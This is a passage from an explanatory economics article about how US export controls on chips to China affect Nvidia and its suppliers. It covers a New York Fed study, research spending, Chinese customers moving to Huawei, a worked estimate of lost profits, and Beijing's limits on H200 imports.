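The size of the effect is less certain. Chinese companies made up only 9.4% of the affected suppliers' customers on average, so an 8.6% fall in total revenue is surprisingly large, though Huawei and other listed companies may have been unusually big customers. The main sample also left out 17 cases in which a supplier's share price reacted more strongly to a later restriction than to the first. This could make the average loss look larger, but Crosignani and colleagues found similar, though noisier, results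 when they included those cases.

The $130 billion is investors' estimate of lost future profits, and investors can overreact. Some may also sell for reasons unrelated to a supplier's prospects. In *Navigating Geoeconomic Risk*, Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli find that mutual funds holding affected suppliers respond by selling shares in companies that export to China. Such selling could push prices down further than the lost business justifies.

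The study provides little evidence about Nvidia since 2023. Its financial data end in 2022, before the AI boom, and it covers restrictions on particular customers, not on chips above a certain performance. It also measures how many customers a supplier has, not how much each of them buys. Nvidia can make up for losing a Chinese customer without finding a new one if Microsoft or Amazon buys more. Reuters reported that Amazon's cloud business agreed in 2026 to install another 2 million Nvidia processors over the following two years.

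### Research and returning customers

Opponents of the controls argue that the losses grow over time because a company with less revenue has less to spend on research, so its next products are worse and it loses more customers. Kress warned in June 2023 that new restrictions would cause a "permanent loss of opportunities" for American industry, although she expected no immediate material effect on Nvidia, according to CNN's *Nvidia says US curbs on AI chip sales to China would cause*.

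Nvidia doesn't seem to be short of money for research. Its operating expenses, which include research, were $5.8 billion in the quarter to October 2025, when it sold almost no H20s. It forecast that they would rise to about $11 billion in the quarter to January 2027, partly because of an extra week and the cost of changing its leadership. Nvidia says it returned $37.0 billion to shareholders in the first nine months of fiscal 2026. It could have spent some of that money on research to make up for lost Chinese revenue.

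The argument is stronger for a supplier with fewer alternatives and less cash. The New York Fed study found lower profits and tighter credit, which make research harder to pay for. But it did not measure research spending, and capital spending held steady. Liberty Street Economics' *The Anatomy of Export Controls* (2024), a summary by the same researchers, takes the steady capital spending as a sign that the controls hurt short-term profits more than long-term investment.

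The second long-run argument is that customers who leave may not come back. A Chinese developer that rewrites its programs for Huawei's chips has less reason to buy Nvidia's when a ban ends. Huang said in May 2025 that the platform that wins China "is positioned to lead globally", according to The Decoder. He expects software written for Chinese chips to help those chips sell in other countries.

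Suppose Nvidia could make a profit of $18 billion a year in China, and a three-year ban led customers who account for a fifth of that profit to leave for good. Nvidia would then lose $3.6 billion a year after the ban ended. At a 10% discount rate, those lost profits would be worth $36 billion on the day the ban was lifted. This assumes Nvidia had chips to spare by then. If it still couldn't meet demand elsewhere, it would lose little, because it could sell those customers' chips to someone else.

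So far, many Chinese customers have wanted to return to Nvidia. They ordered more than 2 million H200s after three years of controls, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia after failing to train a model on Huawei's chips. That could change as Chinese chips improve. *Chip-Exportkontrollen* reports that Huawei now plans to have its next AI chip ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of its earlier schedule. But an earlier launch would not give Huawei more memory, so it may not be able to make many more chips.

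Nvidia sells so little in China partly because Beijing, as well as Washington, restricts its chips. Companies had ordered 2 million H200s, but Beijing was prepared to admit only about 200,000. At $27,000 each, the difference is almost $49 billion, which Nvidia could not have earned that year even if Washington had licensed more. If the H20 ban helped turn Beijing against American chips, Washington is responsible for some of the loss, but lifting the controls now would not be enough to recover it.
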